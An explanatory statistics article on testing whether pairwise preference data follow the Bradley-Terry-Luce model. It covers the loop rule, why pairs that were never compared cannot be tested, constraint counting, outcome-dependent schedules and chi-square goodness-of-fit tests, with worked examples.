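# Testing whether pairwise preference data follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model

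## What does the Bradley-Terry-Luce model claim, and what would contradict it?

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of comparisons between two items at a time: two chess players at a board, two wines at a tasting, two answers from a chatbot. It gives every item i one positive number a_i, the item's strength, and derives the chance of each result from the strengths alone:

p_ij = a_i / (a_i + a_j)

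where p_ij is the probability that i beats j. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the probabilities.

The same model looks simpler in logarithms. Write s_i = log a_i and call it the score of item i. The odds that i beats j are p_ij / p_ji = a_i / a_j, so

log(p_ij / p_ji) = s_i − s_j

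The left-hand side is the log-odds of i beating j, which is zero when the two are evenly matched and positive when i is the favourite. BTL assumes that log-odds are differences of scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change these differences, so people who fit the model fix the scores by a convention, such as making them sum to zero.

This is a strong assumption. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and the model determines the probabilities for all of them from just 99 numbers (a hundred strengths, minus one because their overall scale is arbitrary).

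People have long used the model to rate chess players, sports teams and consumer products. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes two uses in artificial intelligence, which differ in what counts as an item. On leaderboards of large language models, the items are the language models. A person sees two language models' responses to the same prompt and picks one, and each language model gets a single strength that summarises its results over all prompts. In reward modelling, the items are the responses. A reward model is trained on preference comparisons to give a response a numerical score, and the usual training method treats that score as the s_i of the formula above.

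Makur and Singh (2024) point out in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that researchers have put far more effort into estimating BTL strengths than into testing whether such strengths exist. They add that nobody can trust the model's predictions and guarantees where this assumption fails.

### Where the formula comes from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players who had not all met equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave no argument for the formula, but he worked out how to estimate the strengths and applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. The paper was then largely overlooked for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and the chess ratings that Arpad Elo introduced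 in the 1960s are also based on it. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to base any comparison of items on the logarithms of the strengths, because these lie on a linear scale.

The "Luce" in the name is the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 argued for the model from an assumption about choices from menus of any size. His Choice Axiom states, roughly, that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the short derivation. Let p_T(i) be the probability of choosing i from the full menu T. The axiom implies that the probabilities keep their proportions on a smaller menu S, so the probability of choosing i from S is p_T(i) divided by the sum of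 p_T over the items in S. When S contains only i and j, setting a_i = p_T(i) and a_j = p_T(j) gives the BTL formula.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the axiom is vacuous when every menu has two items, because it relates larger menus to smaller ones. Pairwise comparisons that contradict BTL still could not have come from a chooser who obeys the axiom on every menu. But comparisons that agree with BTL don't show whether the chooser would obey the axiom when given three options.

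Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, from maximum entropy to pub-pool conventions. These derivations are a good explanation for the model's popularity, but they aren't evidence that any particular dataset follows it, because each rests on a premise that real comparisons can violate.

### The hypotheses

To contradict BTL, the comparisons have to come from some other model, and the natural candidate is one with no strengths at all. A general pairwise model is any assignment of win probabilities to the pairs that actually met. Makur and Singh let each probability be any number strictly between 0 and 1, with no relation between one pair and the next. Every BTL model is a general pairwise model, but most general pairwise models are not BTL. (Makur and Singh write p_ij for the probability that j beats i, so readers who turn to their paper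 need to swap the subscripts.)

The observation graph has the items as its points and an edge between every two items that someone compared. In a round-robin tournament every pair has an edge, but on a large leaderboard many pairs have none. The usual requirement is that the graph be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any item to any other, because otherwise the separate pieces could not be placed on a common scale. A test can check BTL only on the edges, because a pair that was never compared has no results that could contradict the model.

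The null hypothesis is that the results come from a BTL model on the observed pairs, for some strengths a_1, …, a_n, where n is the number of items. The alternative is that they come from a general pairwise model that is not BTL. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false.

Most of the technical difficulty in testing BTL arises because the hypothesis requires only that the data follow the model for some choice of strengths. In a test of whether a coin is fair, the null hypothesis fixes the probability of heads at one half, so we can calculate in advance how often a fair coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. The BTL hypothesis leaves the strengths open. The players may be evenly matched or very unequal, and the probabilities of the results differ accordingly. A null hypothesis that covers a whole family of distributions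 like this is called composite. A test with a type I error of at most 5% must stay within that limit for every distribution in the family, including the one for which this is hardest, because the tester doesn't know which one is true.

The alternative is also composite, and it includes models arbitrarily close to BTL. If one probability in a BTL triangle changes by a millionth, the triangle no longer satisfies BTL exactly, but no test could detect the change with a realistic amount of data. A failure to reject therefore never shows that BTL holds exactly.

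The test also makes some assumptions under both hypotheses. In Makur and Singh's set-up, each pair has fixed win probabilities, the k comparisons of a pair are independent of one another and of all other comparisons, and the choice of which pairs to compare does not depend on the results. A player who improves during the season violates the first assumption. Rejecting BTL in such a case might reflect that improvement more than the absence of strengths.

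### The loop rule

All BTL models, and no others, share a property that can be stated without mentioning strengths, which makes it useful for testing.

Take three items i, j and k that have all met, and walk round them in a loop, adding up the log-odds on the way. Under BTL the sum is

(s_i − s_j) + (s_j − s_k) + (s_k − s_i) = 0

Each score comes in once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel whatever they are. The same happens on a loop of four items or forty. Turning logarithms back into products gives, for three items,

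p_ij × p_jk × p_ki = p_ik × p_kj × p_ji

This is the loop rule: around any closed loop of items, the product of win probabilities is the same in both directions.

The rule has different names in different fields. The version for three items is Luce and Suppes's product rule, and probabilists call the general version Kolmogorov's criterion for the reversibility of a Markov chain. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) call a tournament that obeys the rule "arbitrage free", by analogy with currency markets in which nobody can profit by exchanging money through several currencies and back into the original one.

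Suppose each pair among players i, j and k plays one game. The left-hand product is the probability that i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, and the right-hand product is the probability of the reverse cycle. Under BTL, neither direction can be more likely than the other, but cycles can still occur. If the three players are equally strong, a quarter of these three-game sets will be circular by chance. So finding a case in a dataset where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A is not evidence against the model.

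BTL implies the loop rule, and the rule is useful because the converse also holds. If a general pairwise model obeys the rule on every loop of the observation graph, then it is a BTL model on that graph. Strang and colleagues prove this with a short, direct construction of the scores.

A connected observation graph has a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that reaches every item without forming a loop. The tree has exactly one path between any two items. We choose one item as the root and give it score 0. To score any other item, we follow its path to the root and add up the log-odds of each item against the next.

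We now check that the scores reproduce the log-odds on every edge. For an edge in the tree, the walk from the root to the farther end is the walk to the nearer end plus that edge, so the difference in scores is the log-odds on the edge.

That leaves the edges outside the tree. Let i and j be two items that met but have no tree edge between them. Going from j to i through the tree, every step contributes a difference of scores, everything in between cancels, and the total is s_j − s_i. Adding the step from i to j closes a loop. By the loop rule the whole sum is zero:

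log(p_ij / p_ji) + (s_j − s_i) = 0

and hence log(p_ij / p_ji) = s_i − s_j, as BTL demands. Finally set a_i = exp(s_i). These are the strengths, and they give back the original probability for every observed pair.

The proof uses the loop rule only for the edges outside the tree. The tree edges fit perfectly whatever their probabilities are, because the scores came from them. If the whole observation graph is a tree, it has no loops, so any results agree with some BTL model and there is nothing to test.

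The proof also assumes that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove a version that allows zero probabilities and menus of any size. Their condition is essentially the same: the product of choice frequencies must be equal in both directions around every cycle in the data.

Checking triangles is enough when every pair has been compared. A loop through four items i, j, k and l splits along the diagonal between i and k into two triangles. The two triangles cross the diagonal in opposite directions, so its log-odds cancel, and if the log-odds around both triangles sum to zero, so do those around the loop. Longer loops split in the same way. This argument requires comparisons along the diagonals, which may be missing from incomplete data. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues,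 2008) shows an incomplete graph that is consistent on every triangle but inconsistent around a loop of six. Strang and colleagues describe four competitors in a ring, each of whom beats the next with probability 0.99. If competitors on opposite sides of the ring never meet, there are no triangles to check, so a test confined to triangles would find no violation even though the tournament is about as cyclic as one could design.

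### One triangle, four answers

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7. What does BTL require of A against C?

The odds of A against B are 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3, and the odds of B against C are the same. Under BTL odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A against C are 49 to 9, which is a probability of 49/58, or 0.845. Strengths of 49, 21 and 9 produce all three numbers. No other value for A against C is compatible with any BTL model. Here are four candidates:

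| Probability that A beats C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | The reverse circle | Consistent with a ranking? | BTL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.027 | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.054 | yes | no |
| 0.845 | 0.076 | 0.076 | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.081 | yes | no |

At 0.3, the three items form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No ranking fits all three preferences, so no set of strengths can fit them either.

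If A's chance of beating C is 0.9, the pairwise model is not BTL, because A beats C more often than the other two results allow. The ranking is still consistent, since A is the best, C is the worst, and their match is the most one-sided. The model is also transitive, meaning that whenever one item usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first usually beats the third. It even satisfies a stricter property that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A's chance of beating C to be at least as large as both A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C.

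A value of 0.6 fails the stricter property because it is less than 0.7, but the preferences are still transitive. Strang and colleagues give a more extreme example: A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.99, and A beats C with probability 0.51. These probabilities still give the consistent order A, B, C, but BTL would put the last one above 0.9998.

So transitivity is necessary for BTL but not sufficient. It is necessary because, under BTL, i usually beats j exactly when a_i is greater than a_j, and the order of numbers is transitive. But transitivity depends only on which side of one half each probability falls, while the loop rule depends on the exact probabilities. A search for cycles can therefore find some departures from BTL but will miss any that leave the ranking intact, like the 0.9 above.

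How much such a departure matters depends on what the model is used for. The 0.9 in this triangle doesn't change the order, so the model still works for ranking, but its prediction of how often A beats C is off by five or six percentage points.

Some departures from BTL are too small to matter in practice. The main rival to BTL, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, also gives each item one score but turns score differences into probabilities with the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. In the triangle above, it puts the probability that A beats C at 0.853, where BTL gives 0.845. Data from a Thurstone–Mosteller model belong to the alternative hypothesis, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Even if both 0.7s were known exactly, it would take roughly 8,000 games between A and C for the gap of 0.008 to reach two standard errors.

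The discussion so far concerns true probabilities, which we cannot observe directly. With ten games per pair, an observed win rate is a multiple of 0.1, so A cannot win 84.5% of the games against C even if the BTL model is exactly right. Observed frequencies will nearly always break the loop rule by a little, so a test is needed to assess whether they break it by more than chance would explain.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model does not show whether the data contradict it. Suppose A wins seven of ten games against B, B wins seven of ten against C, and C wins seven of ten against A. Each player wins ten of twenty games, the same total as if every pairing had split five to five. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting BTL, uses only the schedule and each player's total wins, so it returns three equal strengths in both cases. Equal strengths describe the even splits well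 but hide the strong cycle, and a reader who sees only the fitted strengths cannot tell the two cases apart.

If one win on each leg of the circle is reversed, every player in it loses one win and gains another, so the win totals stay the same. By the loop rule, the old and new results are equally probable under BTL, so an estimator can ignore the difference between them. But a difference in probability between the two directions of a circle would contradict BTL, and the totals don't show it, so a tester has to examine the results pair by pair.

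### When the order of listing matters

So far, "i against j" and "j against i" have meant the same thing, so p_ij + p_ji = 1 by definition, since one of the two must win. In some data the order matters, such as when one football team plays at home, one chess player has the white pieces, or one of two chatbot answers appears first on the screen. An order effect is a change in the win probability that depends on which item comes first. Glickman mentions a term for the advantage of playing white as a standard extension of Zermelo's model, and Makur and Singh cite home advantage in soccer and cricket as something plain BTL cannot capture.

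When the data record which item came first, a general pairwise model can have two separate probabilities per pair. Let p_ij be the probability that i beats j when i comes first, and p_ji the probability that j beats i when j comes first. These probabilities describe different games, so they need not sum to one. Under BTL they must, because the formula doesn't depend on the order, and a_i / (a_i + a_j) and a_j / (a_i + a_j) sum to one. So BTL now requires both the loop rule and p_ij + p_ji = 1 for every observed pair.

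The second requirement does not follow from the first. Suppose three equally good teams each win 60% of their home games against each of the others, so that all six probabilities are 0.6. The product around the loop is 0.216 in either direction, so the loop rule in its product form holds. Yet p_ij + p_ji = 1.2 for every pair, and no strengths can make each team the favourite against the other. A tester needs games in both orders to detect this. Makur and Singh therefore assume that whenever the data include comparisons of i against j, they also include j against i.

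A dataset can fail this second requirement and still follow a model close to BTL. The three teams' results above fit a model with equal strengths and one extra parameter for home advantage, which Fang and colleagues treat as a standard extension of BTL. Rejecting plain BTL would then be correct, but it would not show that the teams have no underlying strengths.

If nobody recorded the order, its effect on the results depends on the schedule. When each pair plays equally often in both orders, the home advantage cancels out and the three teams each win 50% of their games against one another, which hides the order effect. The chess tournaments in Zermelo (2001), *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, the English version of the 1928 paper, had this balance because players usually met twice with alternate colours. An unbalanced schedule is worse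 because it can produce a cycle among identical teams. If A always hosts B, B always hosts C, and C always hosts A, the results without the venues show A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, each 60% of the time.

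## Why can unobserved pairs not be tested?

Suppose a chess club has results for A against B and for B against C, but A and C have never played each other. Nobody can test whether all three pairs follow one BTL model, even with more games between A and B or between B and C.

The probability of the results is a product with one factor for each game, the probability of that game's outcome. A pair that never played contributes no factor. Two models with the same win probabilities for every observed pair therefore give every possible set of results the same probability, however much they differ on the other pairs.

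Let P be a model that follows BTL on all pairs, and let Q be a copy of P in which one unobserved pair has a different win probability. With three or more items, Q is not a BTL model, because the altered pair and any third item form a triangle that breaks the loop rule. For any test, let r be the probability that it rejects when the results come from P. The altered pair is never observed, so results from Q have the same distribution and the test also rejects them with probability r. The type I error probability under P is therefore r, and the type II error probability under Q is 1 − r, which sum to one. The worst-case error probabilities over all BTL models and all alternatives are at least as large, so their sum is at least one.

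A tester who ignores the results and tosses a coin also has false positive and false negative rates that sum to one. The argument doesn't depend on the number of games, so even a million games between A and B would not help. Testing only for large departures from the model doesn't help either, since A's chance of beating C is 0.845 under P but could be 0.01 under Q.

Makur and Singh also note that, for an unobserved pair, no test can distinguish the BTL probability from that probability plus any nonzero Δ. The argument does not depend on the BTL formula, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) repeats it for models that use other curves to turn score differences into probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) gives the result for menus of any size. If some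 menus receive no samples, the worst-case error of any test is that of a random guess.

Rejecting the BTL model for the observed pairs also rejects it for the full set of pairs, because the full set cannot follow one BTL model if the observed pairs within it do not. A failure to reject, however, does not show that the unobserved pairs follow the model.

### Predicting a missing pair

If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, BTL predicts that A beats C with probability 0.845. More games between A and B and between B and C make this prediction more precise but do not test it. With 100 games per observed pair and win rates of exactly 70%, a 95% interval for the prediction runs from about 0.75 to 0.91. With 10,000 games per pair, it runs from 0.837 to 0.853. Both intervals assume that BTL holds and account only for sampling error in the two win rates. If A actually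 beats C 30% of the time, more games between the other pairs would still narrow the interval around 0.845.

Other assumptions fit the same two results equally well, and a general pairwise model allows any probability between 0 and 1 that A is preferred to C.

Testing the prediction requires games between A and C. If they play twenty games and A's chance of winning each is 0.845, A will win nine or fewer less than once in 10,000 attempts. Nine wins would therefore be strong evidence against the BTL prediction. That result would suggest that the three pairs don't fit BTL together, but it wouldn't show which pair is responsible. For example, the results for A–C and B–C would fit a BTL model in which A beats B only 26% of the time. Loops through other players can help to identify the pair that doesn't fit, if those players have played against enough of the three.

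### Counting the constraints

Let m be the number of observed pairs, n the number of items, and c the number of connected components, meaning the separate pieces of the observation graph. Choose a spanning tree in each piece. A piece with five items needs four edges, a piece with eight needs seven, and in total the trees use n − c edges. Any probabilities on those edges agree with some BTL model, as the construction of scores from a tree showed. Each remaining edge closes one loop with its tree, and the loop rule has to hold on that loop. The number of constraints is therefore

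m − n + c

These constraints are independent because each chosen loop contains an edge that no other chosen loop contains. Changing that edge's probability changes the log-odds sum around its loop but not the sums around the other chosen loops. If all these constraints hold, the scores reproduce every observed probability, so no further loops need to be checked.

Counting free parameters gives the same answer. A general pairwise model has m, one for each observed pair, while a BTL model has n − c, because each piece of the graph has its own arbitrary scale. The table applies the formula to four designs for ten items.

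| Design | Observed pairs | Components | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine items each meet one reference item | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Items in a ring, each meeting its two neighbours | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Every item meets every other | 45 | 1 | 36 |
| Two groups of five, all pairs within a group, none across | 20 | 2 | 12 |

The reference design, which compares every item with the same standard, is a tree, so its results cannot contradict BTL. A knockout tournament is also a tree. Each match eliminates one player, so 128 players produce 127 matches, and replaying every match a hundred times would not add a cycle. A preference dataset with one comparison per prompt and no responses shared between prompts has no cycles either. Seshadri and Ugander call a test meaningless in such cases, because without cycles every possible pattern of choice satisfies the null hypothesis. When all menus are pairs, their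 condition for a connected design to contain a cycle is that there are at least as many observed pairs as items.

The ring provides one equation to test. The complete design has 120 triangles but only 36 independent constraints, and checking the 36 triangles that include any one item is enough to test all the constraints. With 100 items, the complete design has 4,851 independent constraints.

The two separate groups have six constraints each. BTL makes no prediction for the 25 pairs across the groups, because the groups have no common scale. If one player from each group meet, the total number of constraints is still 12 (21 − 10 + 1), because their results only fix the scale of one group relative to the other, and any result is consistent with BTL. The total rises to 13 only when a second pair from different groups meets.

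So a pair can be tested only if it has results and lies on a loop. Graph theorists call an edge on no loop a bridge, and a BTL model can match any win probability on a bridge by shifting all the scores on one side of it.

If each pair has played in both orders and the data record which item came first, a general pairwise model has two probabilities per pair, and the number of constraints becomes 2m − n + c. On a tree, this leaves n − 1 constraints, one for each pair, which require p_ij and p_ji to sum to one. A home advantage violates these constraints, so with enough games a test would reject plain BTL even though the tree has no loops. Adding one parameter for a common home advantage removes one constraint, and the remaining n − 2 require the advantage to be the same for every pair. None of these constraints applies to pairs that have not met.

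### Loops without triangles

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their test cannot detect lack of fit on a tree. They work mainly with margins of victory rather than wins and losses. Their null hypothesis is that the expected margin of i over j equals a difference of two scores, which is the BTL condition with margins in place of log-odds. The test fits the scores by least squares, squares the gap between each observed pair's average margin and the fitted difference, and adds up the squares, weighted by the number of games. On a tree the fitted differences match every average margin exactly, so the statistic is zero whatever the results were.

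Singh and Davidov's summary of the theorem is too narrow for incomplete graphs. They write that the test can detect a departure if and only if the pairs in use contain an inconsistent triad, meaning three items whose expected margins do not sum to zero around the triangle. The ring of four competitors whose opposite members never meet is a counterexample to this claim too. Suppose that, on average, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each by one point.

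The expected margins around the ring sum to four points, whereas they would sum to zero under the null hypothesis. Suppose each pair plays 25 games and the margin of a single game has a standard deviation of two points. The average margin for a pair then has a standard error of 0.4, and the sum of the four averages has a standard error of 0.8. The expected sum is five standard errors from zero, so the test would almost always detect the departure even though no triangle is observed.

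Their other results agree with this calculation. They give the number of independent terms in the statistic as the number of observed pairs minus the number of items plus one, which is one for the ring. The formal condition in the theorem, read literally, is also narrower than the summary. It covers only the case in which every pair belonging to an inconsistent triad is unobserved. The ring does not meet that condition because, whatever the missing margin between A and C, at least one of the triads A-B-C and A-C-D is inconsistent, and two of its three pairs are observed. The correct general condition is that some loop of observed pairs has a nonzero sum. Makur and Singh's 2025 paper gives further support with a guarantee for a single cycle of n items, where the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks as the number of comparisons per pair grows.

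Jiang and colleagues show that checking triangles is enough even for an incomplete graph, provided that the observed triangles, once filled in, leave no hole. They also show that a comparison graph can be dense when the underlying data are sparse. In their example, the Netflix prize dataset, more than 99% of the possible ratings are missing, but less than 0.22% of the pairs in the comparison graph are.

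A test with many constraints can still miss a departure from the model. In one simulation, Singh and Davidov gave 30 items a heavily unbalanced schedule, with 20 games for each pair along a chain and for one extra pair, and few or none for nearly all the others. They put a cyclic departure into the triangle that the extra pair closes. Their test on all the pairs, with roughly 390 constraints, detected it in 10.7% of runs. A version restricted to the pairs with at least 20 games, whose graph has that triangle as its only loop, detected it in 68.9%. The restriction helped so much because the departure was among the pairs with plenty of data. If it had been elsewhere, the restricted test would have excluded the pairs that could reveal it.

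### When the pairs are a random sample

The impossibility argument assumes that the observation graph is fixed. A tester who chooses at random which pairs to compare can infer more about the unobserved pairs, because the observed pairs are then representative of them.

Suppose a test uses results from 495 pairs, drawn at random from the 4,950 pairs that 100 items form. Suppose also that P is a BTL model for all 4,950 pairs, and that an alternative Q differs from P only in the probability for one pair. The draw misses that pair with probability 0.9, and the results then have the same distribution under P and Q. In that case, rejecting is an error under P, and not rejecting is an error under Q. The two error probabilities therefore sum to at least 0.9, however many games each drawn pair plays.

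If Q changes D pairs, the same reasoning gives a lower bound equal to the chance that the draw misses all of them, roughly 0.9 to the power D. This is 0.35 for ten changed pairs and just under 0.05 for 29. So with enough games per drawn pair, finding no departure from BTL is good evidence that at most about thirty of the 4,950 pairs depart from it by a sizeable amount. It is hardly any evidence about A against C if the draw left that pair out.

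Seshadri and Ugander take this aggregate view when they define a departure. In their set-up, each observation consists of a randomly drawn menu and a choice from it, and they measure the distance from the null hypothesis by the total variation between joint distributions of menu and choice. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When all 4,950 pairs are equally likely to be drawn, changing the win probability of one pair moves the joint distribution by at most 1/4,950, so even a change from 0.845 to 0.01 is a tiny departure.

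Singh and Davidov simulated random sampling with between 30 and 200 items, comparing each pair once with a fixed probability. The departure from the model involved nine pairs among six items and was four times as large on one of those pairs as on the other eight. When each pair had a one-in-two chance of being compared, the test detected the departure in 42% to 55% of runs, depending on the number of items. With a one-in-three chance, it did so in 31% to 43%. Those rates are close to the chance that the sample included the pair with the large departure, probably because detection depended largely on that pair. The test also required the six suspect items to be specified in advance.

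All this assumes that the observed pairs were chosen at random. Chess organisers often pair players of similar strength, and AI leaderboards may also favour some pairs over others. In such cases, the missing pairs are not a random selection. If they are mostly mismatches, a good fit on close contests only weakly supports predictions about lopsided ones.

Narrowing the alternative hypothesis also makes it possible to test unobserved pairs. The impossibility argument assumes that one probability can change while the others stay fixed, which general pairwise models allow. If BTL and Thurstone–Mosteller were the only candidates, enough data on a suitable set of loops could distinguish between them, and the chosen model would then give a probability for every unobserved pair in a connected graph. Those probabilities would be only as trustworthy as the assumption that no third model is possible.

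### Pairs chosen in the light of the results

Makur and Singh assume that the graph does not depend on the outcomes, and Seshadri and Ugander fix the collection of menus in advance. If the choice of pairs does depend on the outcomes, data that follow BTL can appear to violate it.

Suppose 100 equally good players each play ten games against everyone else, and a website publishes only the pairs in which one player won at least eight. Two equal players produce such a split about 11% of the time, so around 540 of the 4,950 pairs appear on the site. BTL holds exactly, with equal strengths, but every published pair looks like a mismatch. About a quarter of the published triangles will be cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each win rate in such a triangle is 80%, the product of win rates is 0.512 in one direction and 0.008 in the other. A tester who treated the published pairs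 as a schedule fixed in advance would wrongly reject BTL with great confidence.

Deciding when to stop based on the results can have a similar effect. Suppose two equal players play once, then play a second game only if the first player loses. The first player's observed win rate is 1 half the time, one half a quarter of the time, and 0 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.625 rather than 0.5. Applying this rule to A against B, B against C and C against A would tend to produce a cycle among three identical players.

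Adaptive schedules are often sensible for purposes other than testing the model. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the classical model offers no direct guidance on which pair to compare next, and that strength estimates may become unstable when the graph is sparse or poorly connected. A schedule that avoids these weaknesses can improve the estimates, but the usual error guarantees for a test no longer apply if the schedule depends on the results.

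One remedy is to use the early games only to choose the pairs, then test BTL only on new games. Given the early results, the graph is fixed before the new games start. Makur and Singh's 2025 paper proves error bounds that hold at all times as comparisons accumulate, so a tester can look at the results repeatedly, but it still assumes a graph fixed beforehand.

### Which comparisons to add

A missing pair becomes testable only if its two items are compared and the comparison graph already connects them through other items. Each such pair adds exactly one constraint. More comparisons of pairs already observed add no constraints, but they make the existing ones easier to check.

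Comparisons with other items cannot replace the missing comparison. Suppose A and C still have not met, but both have played a new item D. BTL now gives two predictions for A against C, one through B and one through D. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the ring A-B-C-D breaks the loop rule, which is evidence against BTL. If they agree, BTL has passed a test on the four observed pairs, but A could still have any probability of beating C, by the same argument with P and Q.

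When only a few new pairs can be compared, the length of the loops they close matters as well. Suppose ten items form a chain, and each neighbouring pair has been compared 100 times with fairly even results. Comparing the first and last items 100 times closes a loop of ten pairs, and the log-odds sum around it has a standard error of about 0.63. Comparing the first and third items instead closes a triangle, and the standard error of its sum is about 0.35. A departure from the model in one of the triangle's three pairs is therefore easier to detect, but the other seven pairs in the chain remain untested.

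## How do the classical goodness-of-fit tests work?

The classical tests first estimate the item strengths that make the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model fit the data best. They then use those strengths to compute how often each item should have beaten each other item, and measure how far the actual results differ. If even the best-fitting strengths leave gaps larger than chance would explain, no BTL model fits the data.

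### From fitted wins to a chi-square value

Maximum likelihood picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation per item:

wins of i = Σ_j k_ij × a_i / (a_i + a_j)

where k_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for i, so the fitted strengths reproduce every item's total. To solve the equations, start with equal strengths, divide each item's wins by its sum of k_ij / (a_i + a_j), rescale the answers to sum to one, and repeat until they stop changing.

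Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies this to a taste test of four versions of a product, in which nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins of the first version | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 140 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 1 against 3 | 54 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 1 against 4 | 57 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
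| 2 against 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |

Version 1 won about four more comparisons against version 2 than the fit predicts, and about four fewer against versions 3 and 4 together. These gaps must cancel because the fit reproduces version 1's total of 66 wins.

To judge whether the gaps are too large, the likelihood-ratio test compares two maximised likelihoods. A general pairwise model can set each probability equal to the observed frequency, so it fits perfectly. The statistic is twice the logarithm of its likelihood divided by that of the fitted BTL model:

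G² = 2 Σ w_ij log(w_ij / e_ij)

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j, e_ij is the fitted number, and the sum takes in every pair in both directions. Pearson's statistic uses squared gaps instead:

X² = Σ (w_ij − e_ij)² / e_ij

If BTL holds and every pair has many comparisons, both statistics approximately follow a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of independent loop constraints. The taste test has five observed pairs among four items, so it has two degrees of freedom. Bradley obtains G² = 2.02 and X² = 2.00. Under BTL, a value of 2.02 or more occurs 36% of the time, so these data give no reason to doubt the model.

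Bradley also tests whether the four strengths are equal and gets a statistic of 103.06 on three degrees of freedom. This is overwhelming evidence that tasters distinguish the versions, but the test assumes BTL. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) extends tests about the strengths to cases where the number of items grows. Its theorems also assume BTL, so they cannot replace a test of fit.

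### Two triangles with 100 comparisons per pair

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 70 to 30. Every item wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the fitted BTL model gives each item an even chance in every pair. Each pair contributes 2 × (70 log 1.4 + 30 log 0.6) = 16.46 to the likelihood-ratio statistic, for a total of 49.4. With three items, the test has one degree of freedom and a 5% threshold of 3.84. Under BTL, the probability of a statistic at least this large is about two in a trillion.

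In the second triangle, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 90 to 10. A, B and C have 160, 100 and 40 wins in total, and their fitted strengths are in the ratio 6.98 to 2.64 to 1. The table gives the fit for both triangles, for the second with ten times the data, and for a version in which A beats C only 60 times.

| Wins: A over B, B over C, A over C | Fitted wins | G² | X² |
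|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 30 | 50, 50, 50 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 70, 70, 90 | 72.5, 72.5, 87.5 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| 700, 700, 900 | 725.4, 725.4, 874.6 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| 70, 70, 60 | 60.3, 60.3, 69.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

With 100 comparisons per pair, the test does not detect the departure from BTL in the second row, because data that follow BTL would produce a statistic of 1.26 or more about 26% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the corresponding probability is 0.04%. If the true probabilities were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, a 5% test with 100 comparisons per pair would reject BTL only about 20% of the time. Rejecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 620 comparisons per pair.

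The loop rule explains the difference between the triangles. In the 70-30 cycle, the observed log-odds add up to 2.54 around the loop, with a standard error of 0.38. In the second triangle they add up to −0.50, with a standard error of 0.45. The test also detects a violation of the rule in the last row of the table, even though the three results there agree with the order A, B, C, so it can find departures from the model that involve no cycle.

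The test does not identify which pair is responsible for a poor fit. In the second triangle, the fitted wins differ from the observed ones by 2.5 on all three pairs, even though the 90 may look like the source of the problem. The gaps in a triangle are always equal in size because the fit must reproduce each item's total wins.

### What the chi-square tests found in practice

The first such test was for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a rival to BTL based on normal curves. The variance of a raw proportion depends on the unknown probability, so Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, converted each proportion p to the angle whose sine is √p. In degrees, this angle has a variance of about 821/k for k comparisons, almost regardless of the probability. His statistic sums the squared differences between fitted and observed angles and divides by 821/k. He notes that the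 same method works for any model of paired comparisons that leaves some degrees of freedom. On the 70-30 cycle, his statistic is 50.8, close to the other two statistics.

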